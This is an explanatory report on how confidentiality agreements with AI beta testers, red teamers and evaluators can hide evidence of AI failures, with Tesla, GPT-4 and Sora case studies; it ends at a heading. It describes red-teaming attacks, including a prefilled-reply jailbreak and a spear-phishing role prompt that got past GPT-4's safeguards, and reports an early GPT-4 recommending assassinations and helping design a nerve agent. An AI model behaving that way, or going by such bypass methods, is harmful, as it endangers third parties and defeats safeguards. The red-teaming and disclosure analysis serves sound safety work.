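# Non-disclosure terms for early AI users and the loss of failure evidence

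## What confidentiality terms cover and how they can hide failures

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract, signed or accepted with a click, that forbids a person from sharing specified information. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems use NDAs with many early users, who try the systems before general release or in the first deployments. These users are often the first outsiders to see a system make mistakes, behave unsafely or perform worse than its maker claimed. Their records and observations of these problems are failure evidence, and whether anyone else sees that evidence depends partly on what the users agreed to when they got access.

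Some early users are invited testers in a beta programme, in which a selected group of outsiders tries a nearly finished product. They usually work unpaid, in exchange for early access. Others are business customers, such as hospitals or banks, that run a limited pilot or buy the system under an enterprise contract and try it on real work. Their NDA is typically a few paragraphs inside the general terms of service. A third group works solely on testing. It includes red teamers, who deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave to find its flaws, and outside evaluators, organisations separate from the developer that test a model and report on it. Their access can be extensive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that the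 developer Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

### What the clauses forbid

The definition of confidential information is the clause to read first, because every other duty depends on it. In beta programmes, the definition normally covers failures. *Beta Agreements From A to Z*, a guide from the contract software vendor Ironclad, lists bugs, unreleased features and development timelines as information testers must keep confidential.

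When a system generates text or images, its output is the evidence of a failure, so a tester who may not show the output can only assert that it was bad. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* bar customers from disclosing "Generated Output to a third party" without written permission. The ban dates back to at least the 2023 version of the terms, though Google now exempts many named models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, when customers use them on its main enterprise platform.

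SpaceXSI, the SpaceX company that offers the Grok models to businesses, draws the line elsewhere. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) the customer owns the outputs, but "performance information relating to the Services" is confidential without anyone having to mark it so. A customer could arguably publish one absurd answer and still breach the contract by publishing how often absurd answers came back. (Whether one answer is already "performance information" is the kind of question a cautious lawyer settles by telling the client to publish nothing.)

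Many contracts also require the developer's approval before a tester publishes anything. Google's ban lifts if Google agrees in writing, and OpenAI has required its approval before some outside evaluators could publish. These terms let the developer decide whether results are published, even though a bad result would hurt the developer most.

Bans on speaking to the press tend to cover other public statements too. Customers of Amazon's cloud-computing business agree not to issue a press release "or make any other public communication" about their use of the services (AWS, 2026). Taken literally, that includes conference talks and blog posts as well as interviews.

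Confidentiality terms can restrict testing as well as the publication of results. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which governed business use of Grok in May, forbade customers to use any tools to "benchmark" the services, or measure their performance systematically. SpaceXSI dropped that line from its general restrictions in October but kept performance information confidential. The AWS service terms (2026) let customers publish benchmarks of finished products if they give enough detail for others to repeat the test and accept that AWS may benchmark their products in return. This permission prevails over the customer agreement where the two conflict. For betas, however, AWS owns the tester's "Test Observations", which include anything the tester notices about performance, and the tester may use them only for internal evaluation.

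Some terms make the arrangement itself secret. AWS treats even the existence of a beta as confidential. SpaceXSI treats its contract terms and prices as confidential, which matters mainly for negotiated deals, since anyone can read the standard form on its website. In May, xAI also reserved the right to put non-public betas under terms separate from its main agreement, so an outsider could not tell what those testers had accepted.

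The confidentiality duties in these terms last much longer than an embargo, which bans publication only until a set date or event, such as the product's release. An AWS tester loses access to a beta when the finished version comes out, but must keep AWS's confidential information secret for five years after the whole customer agreement ends. SpaceXSI's terms also set a five-year duty, which lasts longer for anything that remains a trade secret.

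### Who may hear of a failure

A failure report can go to the developer, a regulator, other developers or the public. The developer can repair the fault, and a regulator can check whether the repair happened or order the product off the market. Other developers can look for the same fault in their own systems. Members of the public, including prospective buyers and independent researchers, can decide how far to trust the product.

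A single clause may allow one of these routes and block another. AWS beta testers can tell AWS everything they observe but are not allowed to volunteer the same observations to the public. So a company can truthfully say it welcomes reports of failure while its contract bars testers from sharing those reports with anyone else.

SpaceXSI permits a customer to disclose what a law or a valid order requires, including an order from a regulator. The customer must first give the company reasonable notice, where that is lawful, and a chance to contest or narrow the demand. The exception does not cover a customer who reports to a regulator voluntarily, who would need some other law that overrides the contract.

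Confidentiality terms can also keep evidence of failures from other developers. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on systems for reporting AI flaws, points out that one flaw can affect several AI systems at once, and that security researchers have developed formal procedures for alerting many vendors together. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block, can work on more than one company's model. A red teamer who has promised to discuss it with only one company cannot warn the others.

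Under SpaceXSI's terms, a customer may share confidential information with staff and advisers, and also with genuine prospective acquirers or investors who need it and are themselves under a duty of confidence. If Grok performed badly, the customer may therefore tell a firm that is thinking of acquiring the customer, but not a firm that is deciding whether to buy Grok for its own use.

### Why companies ask for secrecy

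Developers have real trade secrets, and early users can come across them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who work inside a company are likely to see more sensitive material than remote testers, sometimes by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that a model's owner may reasonably want proof of an evaluator's own security practices, because information can also leak from an evaluator with privileged access. Trade-secret protection generally depends on the owner taking reasonable steps to keep the secret, so a developer that let testers talk freely could lose the legal protection as well as the secret.

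There is a strong case for keeping an unfixed flaw private at first, because anyone who posts a working jailbreak on the day of its discovery gives it to every user with bad intentions. In computer security the accepted practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. *FLARE-AI* explains that this lets organisations act before attackers do. The research it cites found that disclosure by outsiders improved security and made companies release patches much faster. Coordinated disclosure therefore supports a temporary embargo, but gives little support to a ban that runs for years after the fix.

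Companies also argue that an early version does not represent the product. AWS warns that its betas may contain errors and defects and may differ from the final release. A screenshot of a fault that was fixed two weeks later can mislead buyers for years, and the tester who posted it will probably never correct it. This is a fair concern for betas, though including a date and version number with the screenshot would address much of it. It doesn't explain why customers should keep quiet about the performance of a product already on sale.

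The argument that confidentiality secures access is harder to answer. Outsiders mostly have no right to test a developer's systems, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that their access still depends on the developer's discretion. If a developer would otherwise allow no test, a confidential test is better, because at least the developer learns of the failure and can fix it. But nobody outside the company can check whether it would refuse a test without confidentiality. METR's visit to Anthropic is some evidence that access need not depend on full secrecy, because the company gave unusually deep access and an outline of METR's findings is still public.

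Charnock and colleagues also name a motive that companies are less likely to state publicly, the worry that evaluators will uncover improprieties and so create legal or reputational trouble. A broadly drafted clause covers embarrassing findings as well as trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive details while the evaluator keeps editorial control, so that a finding cannot be suppressed merely because it is unfavourable.

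### How selective silence changes the numbers

Suppose 100 companies each pilot the same AI system (all figures here are invented). The system does what the buyer wanted in 70 pilots and fails in 30. Most of the satisfied companies publish something, but most of the disappointed ones do not, some because of their contracts and some because they do not want to announce a failed project.

| | Took place | Published | Unpublished |
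|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| Failures | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| All pilots | 100 | 69 | 31 |

A reader who collects every published account finds 6 failures in 69 pilots, or about 9%, but the true rate is 30%. No company has lied, and all 69 accounts may be accurate.

The distortion comes from the difference between the two publication rates. Companies published 90% of successes and 20% of failures, so a success was 4.5 times as likely to reach print. In terms of odds:

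published odds of failure = true odds × (share of failures published ÷ share of successes published)

Here the true odds of failure are 30 to 70. Multiplying them by 0.2/0.9 gives the odds the reader sees, 6 to 63. If companies had published half of their failures and half of their successes, the reader would have had fewer accounts but would still have found a failure rate of 30%. A confidentiality term that suppressed good and bad news equally would deprive the public of information without biasing what remained. In practice, a developer that can approve or block publication has good reason to approve good news. Medical researchers know this distortion from drug trials and call it publication bias.

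A reader cannot correct for this from the published accounts alone, because systems with different failure rates can produce the same public record. A different system could have had only 70 pilots, of which 63 succeeded and 7 failed, with one failure unpublished. Its public record would also show 63 successes and 6 failures, but its true failure rate would be 10%.

A list of the pilots would help a great deal, even without their results. A reader who knew there had been 100 pilots could tell that the results of 31 were missing. The failure rate would be 6% if all the missing pilots had succeeded and 37% if they had all failed. That range is wide, but it accounts for the missing results. The list would also show whom to ask for them.

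Such lists are hard to compile from outside. AWS customers are not allowed to reveal that a beta exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessments of its models without naming who carried them out. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of possible disclosure about evaluations inside companies, from no information, to a bare statement that a review occurred, to a detailed report. Even the bare statement would let outsiders add the test to the list.

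*Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, a paper on employers, argues that the absence of complaints is weaker evidence of quality when more people have signed NDAs. Without a list, readers may give that absence too much weight.

### Silence beyond the contract

People who have signed an NDA may also keep quiet about things it leaves them free to discuss, because the definitions are vague and a mistake can be expensive. SpaceXSI caps most damages at a year's fees but exempts breaches of confidentiality from the cap, and it can ask a court for an injunction. It can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. AWS may withdraw a beta at any time. A tester who hopes to be invited to the next beta has a reason to stay quiet even when the contract doesn't require it.

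The closest evidence on this comes from employment. In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2026), Sockin, Sojourner and Starr used millions of reviews on Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers, to study what happened after California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that average ratings fell by about 6%, mostly at firms whose ratings were already low. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros", which is roughly the asymmetry in the invented example.

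An earlier version of the work, by Sockin and colleagues (2022), also found more complaints to federal agencies. Those agencies generally accept a worker's complaint regardless of what the worker has signed, so the increase suggests that some people had not filed complaints they were free to make. Similarly, *Building Human Capital* cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that limits on NDAs led to substantially more workplace-safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers.

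These results apply only loosely to AI. The same state laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, so the narrower NDAs cannot account for all of the results, and a business customer does not depend on an AI supplier as a worker depends on a wage. Sockin and colleagues also argue that NDAs hurt the better employers because job seekers cannot tell them from the worse ones, and this seems to apply to AI as well. A developer whose pilots fail one time in ten has the same problem if its public record looks just like that of a rival whose pilots fail three times in ten.

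## Tesla's driver-assistance beta and the regulator's objection

A regulator objected in writing to Tesla's NDA for early users. In October 2020 Tesla gave a limited number of employees and customers a beta version of software it calls Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite the name, FSD is a driver-assistance system. It steers, turns and responds to traffic lights on city streets, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. The testers saw those mistakes before other outsiders did, in traffic among pedestrians and drivers who had not agreed to take part.

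Tesla picked the testers itself, without taking applications. Most seem to have been committed fans, according to Vice's *How Tesla's 'Self-Driving' Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics*, and many owned Tesla shares or earned benefits by referring new buyers. Teslarati (2021), a news site that follows the company, put their number at about 2,000 and repeated a claim that none had recorded an accident. Outsiders could not check this because Tesla published no data on the beta's performance. They had only the videos that testers posted on YouTube.

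### What the testers agreed to

In September 2021 Vice reported that every tester had signed an NDA, and it confirmed the wording with several of them. The agreement barred testers from speaking to the media and from giving journalists test rides. It did not ban videos, but Tesla encouraged testers to post "responsibly and selectively" and to consider sharing fewer videos, only those they found interesting or worthy. Tesla also reminded them that a lot of people wanted the company to fail.

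Advice like this can bias the public record more than a complete ban would, because testers keep posting but choose what to post. Someone who admires the company and owns its shares would probably rather post a smooth drive than a near miss.

On 14 September, Galileo Russell, a tester and Tesla investor, posted a video of several attempts to drive under the Seattle monorail, whose supports run down the middle of the road. On one attempt the car unexpectedly swerved right, across a crosswalk and towards several pedestrians, and Russell had to brake and take the wheel. Taylor Ogan, who owns a hedge fund, posted a clip of that moment on Twitter. Russell told Ogan to delete it and threatened to contact Ogan's employer. Ogan said that Russell was afraid of losing access to the beta, according to Electrek's *Tesla tells Full Self-Driving beta testers to share 'selectively'*. Russell then deleted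 the original video and told viewers that Tesla did not want testers sharing every clip.

Days after the report, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told a conference on 28 September: "I don't know why there's an NDA, we probably don't need it" (Business Insider, 2021). He added that testers were not really following it anyway. Tesla had little to lose from the remark. It was about to admit roughly 1,000 new drivers a day, and Electrek's *Elon Musk says Tesla shouldn’t have an NDA for its Full Self-Driving* (2021) points out that it would then lose control of what people saw anyway.

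Jalopnik's *Tesla Does Away With The NDA On FSD Beta Footage* (2021) bases its claim that Tesla dropped the NDA on a tweet and screenshots of an email. On 11 October, Musk joked on Twitter that something, apparently the NDA, would "be available in perforated rolls". Screenshots posted by owners showed no NDA in the email announcing version 10.2 of the beta. It isn't clear whether Tesla also released earlier testers from the agreements they had already signed.

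### The letter of 12 October

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and can seek recalls, sent its letter the next day, so the letter cannot have prompted the change. NHTSA (2021) wrote that any agreement that might prevent or dissuade testers from reporting safety concerns to the agency was "unacceptable". Its chief counsel, Ann Carlson, explained that NHTSA relies on consumers' reports to find possible defects.

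Carlson also objected that even "limitations on sharing certain information publicly" made it harder for NHTSA to obtain safety information. A contract can set separate rules for telling a regulator and telling the public, but NHTSA was part of the audience for testers' public posts. It had learned of the NDA from published reports.

NHTSA also had trouble trying the software itself, which left it heavily dependent on other people's accounts. The agency owned a Tesla with the FSD option, and in January 2022 it emailed the company to ask why the beta had not arrived. Tesla was then admitting drivers according to a safety score, and the agency said it had done its best to earn a good one. Musk agreed to give it access after the email surfaced on social media, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla To Give NHTSA Access To FSD Beta After Old Request Surfaces*.

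NHTSA had raised a similar objection with Tesla five years earlier, in 2016, when the company was asking some customers to sign a "Goodwill Agreement" in return for free or discounted repairs. NHTSA called this a "troublesome nondisclosure agreement", as IndustryWeek's *Tesla Denies Pressuring Customers to Hush up Complaints* (2016) recounts, and Tesla denied pressing anyone to keep quiet. NHTSA's spokesman said the agency had immediately raised with Tesla any wording that implied customers should not contact the agency, according to Inverse's *Tesla's Non-Disclosure Agreements About Defects are "Unacceptable," Say Feds*.

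This time it attached a special order, a legal demand for information, with four requests. Tesla had to:

1. describe how testers entered into the NDA, for example by signature or by accepting terms of use, and whether employees did so differently from customers;
2. supply a copy of every NDA with testers who were not employees;
3. supply a copy of every NDA with testers who were employees;
4. state whether ordinary owners had to accept any terms that would prevent or discourage them from discussing Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, and supply those terms.

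NHTSA's definition of an NDA covered any agreement that "limits or discourages in any way" what testers share with people outside Tesla, so Tesla could not leave out the passage about selective sharing by arguing that it was only advice.

Tesla had to answer under oath by 1 November. A late or incomplete answer could cost it up to $22,992 a day, to a maximum of $114,954,525, and falsifying or withholding information could also bring criminal penalties. These penalties applied only to Tesla's answer. NHTSA did not order Tesla to drop the NDA or to tell testers that they were free to contact the agency.

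### Tesla's answer

Neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published an answer to the special order. Mihalascu's *Tesla Submits Partial Response In NHTSA Probe But It's Confidential* (2021) reports that Tesla sent NHTSA a confidential response in October 2021, but it concerned separate questions about Autopilot that the agency had asked in August. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), a summary of the agency's investigation into Tesla crashes with stopped emergency vehicles, lists the special order among the steps taken but does not describe Tesla's reply or make any finding about the NDA.

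Tesla may well have given NHTSA a full answer in private. The agency's order explained how to claim confidentiality. When a company claims it for an entire submission, the agency releases no public version, as NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2021) shows for another Tesla response in the same investigation. Shepardson (2022) reported for Reuters that Tesla had repeatedly sought confidential treatment for what it sent the agency.

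The central legal question, whether the NDA barred testers from complaining to regulators, is still open. Vice never released the full text, and the excerpts it printed do not mention regulators, as Electrek's *Tesla is under pressure from NHTSA over Full Self-Driving Beta NDA* (2021) notes. A ban on talking to the media does not, on its face, cover a complaint to a government agency, but a tester who worried about losing access might not have wanted to risk filing one.

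### What the crash reports add

By the time of the letter, NHTSA had another source of failure evidence. A standing order it issued in June 2021 requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance or automated driving systems. A driver's NDA does not affect this duty, because the duty falls on the company.

Through compulsory reporting, NHTSA learned of crashes it had missed. During the emergency-vehicle investigation, the agency added six crashes to its original list. Three happened after the investigation opened, and the other three were older. NHTSA learned of two of the older crashes from Tesla's answer to an information request. It learned of the third, a 2020 collision with a police vehicle in El Paso, from a March 2022 report under the standing order.

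Some of Tesla's crash reports have come very late. The order required the company to report a crash within one or five days of learning about it, depending on the rules in force at the time. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The agency followed up in October with formal questions in its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

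The public also sees less of each report than the agency does. NHTSA publishes the data, but its reporting form has let companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. Without the narrative, which would describe what the car did, the public can seldom tell whether the software caused a crash.

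Tesla has continued to ask for confidentiality. In December 2025 it sent NHTSA data on 22 incidents from the standing order, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers everything the company marked in that submission. In a request from another investigation, Tesla argued that "nefarious actors" could use such information to smear its brand, and that NHTSA had a long history of keeping it private. The first argument closely resembles Tesla's warning to beta testers about people who wanted the company to fail. The second is a fair point against the agency, which objected to limits on what drivers could tell the public but, by Tesla's account, routinely kept this kind of company information private.

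More fundamentally, crash reports cover only crashes. Russell's car hit nobody in Seattle because Russell braked, so Tesla had no crash to report. NHTSA could learn of such an event only if the driver complained or posted about it, or if the agency asked Tesla for its records.

In 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into cars that allegedly ran red lights, entered opposing lanes or went straight on from turn-only lanes while FSD was engaged. By 3 December of that year the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports under the standing order and 4 media reports that might be relevant, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Some of these may describe the same event, but complaints made up more than three quarters of the items, so an NDA that discouraged drivers from complaining would have weakened the largest source. The case was then still a preliminary evaluation, a stage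 the agency must get past before it can seek a recall.

The NHTSA case file shows that Tesla had already recalled cars with the FSD beta in February 2023, partly because of one of these faults. The software could drive straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane.

### How much the NDA suppressed

The videos are good evidence that the NDA did not completely hide FSD's failures. Footage of the system driving badly was easy to find, and Jalopnik noted that Tesla had not had it taken down. Kim Paquette, a tester in Rhode Island, had to intervene several times a minute during an 18-minute drive on version 10 and posted the video. At least one reviewer drove a tester's car despite the media ban, and InsideEVs reported that such videos stayed online.

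A failure a few months old could still be relevant, although one tester defended holding clips back by telling Vice that the software was improving so fast that an old video would mislead people. Paquette found version 10 failing at tasks that earlier versions had managed. Steve Casner, a NASA researcher who studies how people use automated machines, told Vice that this was to be expected, since a car that passes a test today may fail it tomorrow.

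None of this shows what share of failures testers kept to themselves, and the direct evidence on that is thin. Russell deleted one video and promised to be more selective in future. Electrek asserted, without giving a number, that plenty of people had limited what they shared because of the NDA and fear of retaliation. There is clearer evidence of the media ban's effect. Vice describes approaching eight testers. Three declined to speak on the record and four did not respond. The last agreed to talk anonymously, citing the NDA, and only if the reporter did not ask specifically about what FSD could do.

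Testers also had reasons besides the NDA to stay silent. Most of those who turned Vice down feared losing access to the beta, not a lawsuit. Two said they mainly did not want to make Tesla look bad, so they might have refused even without a contract. Rafael Santoni, another tester, reported leaving at least 90% of test drives unpublished because editing them would take too long. Unless Santoni chose what to publish without regard to how the car performed, those choices could hide more failures than the NDA did.

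Almost nothing is known about the NDA's effect on reports to the regulator, which were Carlson's main concern. No tester seems to have said publicly that the NDA stopped them from complaining to NHTSA, though a tester who obeyed it would be unlikely to say so. NHTSA could look for an effect in its own files by comparing complaints per mile before and after October 2021, when Tesla dropped the NDA. It may now have the mileage figures, because in its 2025 investigation it asked Tesla for the miles driven each month with FSD engaged, including under the beta. The comparison would still be hard to interpret, because Tesla began admitting thousands of ordinary owners just as it dropped the NDA, and they were probably more willing to complain than the fans it had chosen first.

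## Invited testers of GPT-4 and Sora

OpenAI has twice been in dispute with early users it invited. In 2022 it let outsiders test its language model GPT-4 before release, and removed one of them from the programme for discussing the model with people outside the company. In 2024 a group of artists with early access to Sora, its video generator, protested against the terms by opening the tool to everyone. No agreement from either programme appears to be public, so most of the evidence comes from what testers have said since.

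### Labenz and the early GPT-4

Nathan Labenz co-founded Waymark, a company that uses AI to make video adverts. Waymark was a paying customer of OpenAI, and Labenz regularly sent OpenAI detailed feedback. In August 2022 OpenAI emailed Waymark access to an unnamed model that turned out to be GPT-4. The model impressed Labenz so much that he asked to join a safety review, and OpenAI added him to its red team. Labenz recalls in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023) that he tested the model unpaid for two months, working 80 hours a week.

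OpenAI had trained this early version to satisfy the user but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When testers asked how to kill as many people as possible, it made suggestions. Labenz posed as someone desperate to slow AI down, and after a few exchanges the model recommended assassinating leading figures in the field and named some. OpenAI later supplied a "safety" version and told testers to expect it to refuse unsafe requests. It refused the plain question about mass killing but answered once Labenz had typed the start of its reply ("happy to help"). In a fuller account on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Labenz says OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce the problem.

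Labenz told OpenAI he supported launching GPT-4 because the good would far outweigh the bad. He thought the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe even without safeguards, but he worried about its successors. He asked whether the model had to meet any conditions before release, and what would happen if OpenAI could not control a stronger one. Staff said they could not tell him. A tester in that position sees the model's failures without knowing whether anyone is fixing them.

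Labenz warned the team that he might have to tell someone more senior and, by his account, they neither approved nor objected. He then described the model to a few friends in AI safety research, who advised him to go to OpenAI's board. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Soon afterwards the staff running the red team called him into a video meeting and ended his participation because he had been "talking to people outside of OpenAI". One of the people he had consulted, a fellow red teamer, had reported him. Labenz believes this person feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build others. The board member wrote that Labenz was said to be guilty of "indiscretions" and that the board would take the matter from there.

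OpenAI had some reason to complain, since Labenz had described an unreleased product to people who were not supposed to know about it. But he had not gone to the press, and he took his concern to the body that oversaw the company.

Labenz is the only source for the removal and the conversations that led to it. He keeps everyone else in the story anonymous, and he concedes that his memory of what the board member told him may be slightly "corrupted" because he has recalled it so often. OpenAI does not seem to have given its own version. Other testers' accounts offer a check on his low opinion of the red team, which he describes as about 30 people, only half of them active. Murgia (2023), in the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*, puts the number at 50 over six months. More than a dozen of them, including Labenz, spoke to the newspaper, and many called the safety assessment rigorous.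 Sherwood News reports that most of the red teamers it interviewed found the process robust. Labenz saw only two months of the work, near the beginning, which may explain part of the difference.

It is unclear what Labenz had signed, as he mentions no NDA of his own in the essay. Rachel Freedman recalls in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that testers of the unreleased GPT-4 had to sign an NDA covering even the programme's existence, and that OpenAI has since released them from it. But Freedman remembers only 5 to 10 researchers, so Labenz may have been in a different group. Waymark's contract as a customer may also have contained a confidentiality clause.

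According to Labenz, the staff who removed him called his conversations inappropriate and did not cite a contract. OpenAI could presumably withdraw an unpaid tester's access even if the tester had broken no agreement.

### What came out at the launch

Most of the silence about the early model ended when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The company also published a system card that day, which describes a model's risks and how the developer tested for them. OpenAI was fairly frank about the early version and printed some of its worst output, including an email threatening someone with gang rape, though Labenz complained that this appeared around page 90 of a dry technical report.

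About a day after the launch, he described the early model's answers on another podcast, and he rebroadcast the episode on his own show, The Cognitive Revolution, as *GPT4*. The public therefore learned of these failures five to seven months after he saw them.

A month later Murgia quoted many of the testers by name. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, had used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. He then connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and used it to find somewhere to make the agent. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, found that GPT-4 invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English, and that later versions still stereotyped marginalised groups. Lauren Kahn, a security researcher, had not expected such detailed instructions for a cyberattack on military systems, but saw the answers become considerably safer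 during the testing.

An NDA still in force would probably have kept so many people from talking so openly. Their openness and Freedman's recollection suggest that confidentiality in the GPT-4 programme worked much like an embargo that ended at launch. The public could not use the early version before then, so people lost little by not hearing about its faults.

The one exception was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had been running a version of GPT-4 since February. Even the specialists on that podcast had only just found out. For about five weeks, some members of the public were using the model while its testers had still said nothing publicly about it.

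### What Labenz kept back for longer

One of the faults Labenz found was still present after the launch. During the red teaming, the model had complied when he asked it to carry out spear phishing, in which a fraudster wins a particular person's trust to extract private information. His prompt explicitly told the model that it was a hacker, that it had to get the target's mother's maiden name, and that it would go to jail if the target became suspicious.

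Labenz reported this to OpenAI in 2022. He tried the same prompt on each new version and emailed the company every time it worked. Staff thanked him for the feedback. The prompt worked on every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in November 2023, and a slightly subtler prompt worked on that version too.

He did not describe the fault publicly until that month, more than a year after he first reported it and eight months after the model went on sale. Two weeks after the launch, he had told listeners of The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg* only that weaknesses remained and that he would keep the details private at least until OpenAI had a chance to fix them. Coordinated disclosure begins the same way, but he and OpenAI had not agreed on a date when the secrecy would end. A 90-day limit starting at the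 launch, for example, would have run out in June.

Labenz says he waited because he did not want to teach people how to commit a crime and because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI featured Waymark on its website, which his colleagues were proud of, and after his removal he was reluctant to get into another dispute. He does not say that a contract stopped him. The first reason would have applied to any responsible researcher, but he acknowledges that it weakened over the year as other models that would do the same thing became freely available.

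He was silent about his removal for about as long. In the March episode he said that the programme had eventually "wound down", and gave no hint that OpenAI had removed him from it. He disclosed the removal on 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Before then, he felt, telling the story would have come across as an attack on OpenAI. Labenz thought the board member's unfamiliarity with GPT-4 might help explain the dismissal, though he doubted his own complaint had caused it. Nearly everyone involved has denied that the dispute was about safety.

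By then Labenz no longer wanted to attack OpenAI. It had launched ChatGPT in late 2022 with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and when he tried his old red-team prompts on it, he found the safeguards far better than any he had seen as a tester. He emailed the company to say so. Over the following year he came to think that OpenAI had always done more safety work than it had shown him, and by August 2023 he found it hard to imagine a better set of companies leading the field. He still held that OpenAI had never got GPT-4 fully under control. The year's delay was therefore due partly to fear and partly to his changed view of the company, which might have changed sooner if staff had answered his questions. Labenz later told OpenAI that telling red teamers so little could radicalise some of them, and it replied that it would do some things differently in future.

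### The Sora protest

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024, and for most of that year the public saw only occasional demonstration clips. About 300 artists had free access, according to a group of them who later protested. On 26 November, this group put up a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone could type a description and receive a Sora video. The page passed each request to OpenAI's servers. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, points out that the artists had therefore leaked only access to Sora, and that leaking the model itself would have been far more damaging.

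OpenAI closed the route after about three hours. *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024), an account by one of the organisers, reports that visitors had made 217 videos by then.

In an open letter, the artists protested that a company valued at $150 billion was using hundreds of them as unpaid bug testers, while a select few would have a film screened. They also objected that "every output needs to be approved by the OpenAI team before sharing", and concluded that the programme was less about creative expression and critique than about advertising. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* describes them as accusing OpenAI of forcing testers to share only positive feedback. That goes further than the letter, in which the artists did not mention any clip that OpenAI refused to approve.

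OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and nobody had to give feedback or use the tool. Testers only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves while it was in development, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). OpenAI's account sounds much milder than the artists', but both could be accurate. If a developer treats a model's output as confidential, as Google does in its preview terms, testers who must protect confidential details also cannot share videos without permission. In the replies these outlets carried, OpenAI did not deny that it approved each video.

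It is hard to say what evidence of failure the approval rule held back. The artists named no faults in Sora, though they called themselves bug testers and had presumably found some. Under the rule, OpenAI could approve impressive clips and block bad ones, a choice Tesla had left to its testers while advising them to be selective. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to check clips first, because realistic video can deceive people and the company was still working on Sora's safeguards. Outsiders would need to know how many clips testers submitted and how many OpenAI rejected to judge how the rule worked in practice, and neither side seems to have published those figures.

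The three hours of open access didn't do much to fill the gap either. Visitors could post anything, but the ones Goldman and TheWrap mention were showing off what Sora could do. The videos also disappeared from the Hugging Face page when OpenAI cut the connection.

The secrecy may not have lasted long. OpenAI released Sora to paying users on 9 December, 13 days after the protest. If the duty of confidence covered only the development phase, testers could have published their failed clips from around then, though any subscriber could by then have made new failed clips.

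Elwes writes that the protesters knowingly gave up access to Sora and any future OpenAI programme. They had less to lose than Labenz, whose company built its product on OpenAI's models and benefited from the publicity. But they were a minority. Fewer than 20 named artists and collectives signed the original letter, along with an unknown number of anonymous testers, and the rest of the 300 may have been content, indifferent or afraid. OpenAI suspended access for all of them while it investigated, including those who had taken no part in the protest. Testers who expect such a suspension have a reason to discourage one another from speaking out.

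### OpenAI's terms for individual testers since 2022

OpenAI made its arrangements with individual red teamers more formal in 2023, when it invited experts to apply to a standing Red Teaming Network. It promised to pay every member for time spent on a project. Most of the GPT-4 testers Murgia interviewed had received about $100 an hour, but Labenz had received nothing and says nobody mentioned payment to him.

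The new terms were no looser on confidentiality. OpenAI (2023) told applicants that members would work under an NDA and that projects might "remain confidential for an indefinite period". Members could still publish their own research. OpenAI added that it had published many red-team findings in system cards and blog posts, but the company decides which findings to include in those documents. It did not promise to release testers from their NDAs at a model's launch, as it seems to have done for some GPT-4 testers. It also did not promise to tell them what it had done about their reports, or to let them take a concern to the board without losing their place.

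It is unclear whether OpenAI has changed these terms for individuals since 2023. They do not apply to everyone who tests its models, because testing organisations negotiate their own contracts and people who report jailbreaks for a bounty accept separate rules.

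## Outside evaluators who need OpenAI's approval to publish

Organisations that test OpenAI's models under contract often see more than its individual testers did. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI gave some of them early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to its chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before it answers). In return, these organisations sign an NDA and let OpenAI review and approve their reports before publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains this policy and reprints parts of the contracts in an appendix. At least one version of the contract makes its own terms confidential, so an evaluator who signed it could not have published them.

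### What the contract excerpts say

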